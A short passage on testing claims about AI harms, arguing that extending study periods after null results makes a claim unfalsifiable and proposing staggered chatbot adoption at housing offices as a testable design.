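People who expect slow harm can reply that two weeks was too short for emotional state to change. That may be true, but it is a new prediction that needs its own test. If they lengthen the period every time a study finds no effect, the critics are right that the claim can't be disproved.

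Claims about whole societies are harder to test, because nobody can compare the world economy with one without AI. Researchers can still test narrower versions. For example, if some housing offices adopt a chatbot a year before others, researchers can state beforehand which applicants they expect to lose out, then compare decisions at the two groups of offices.
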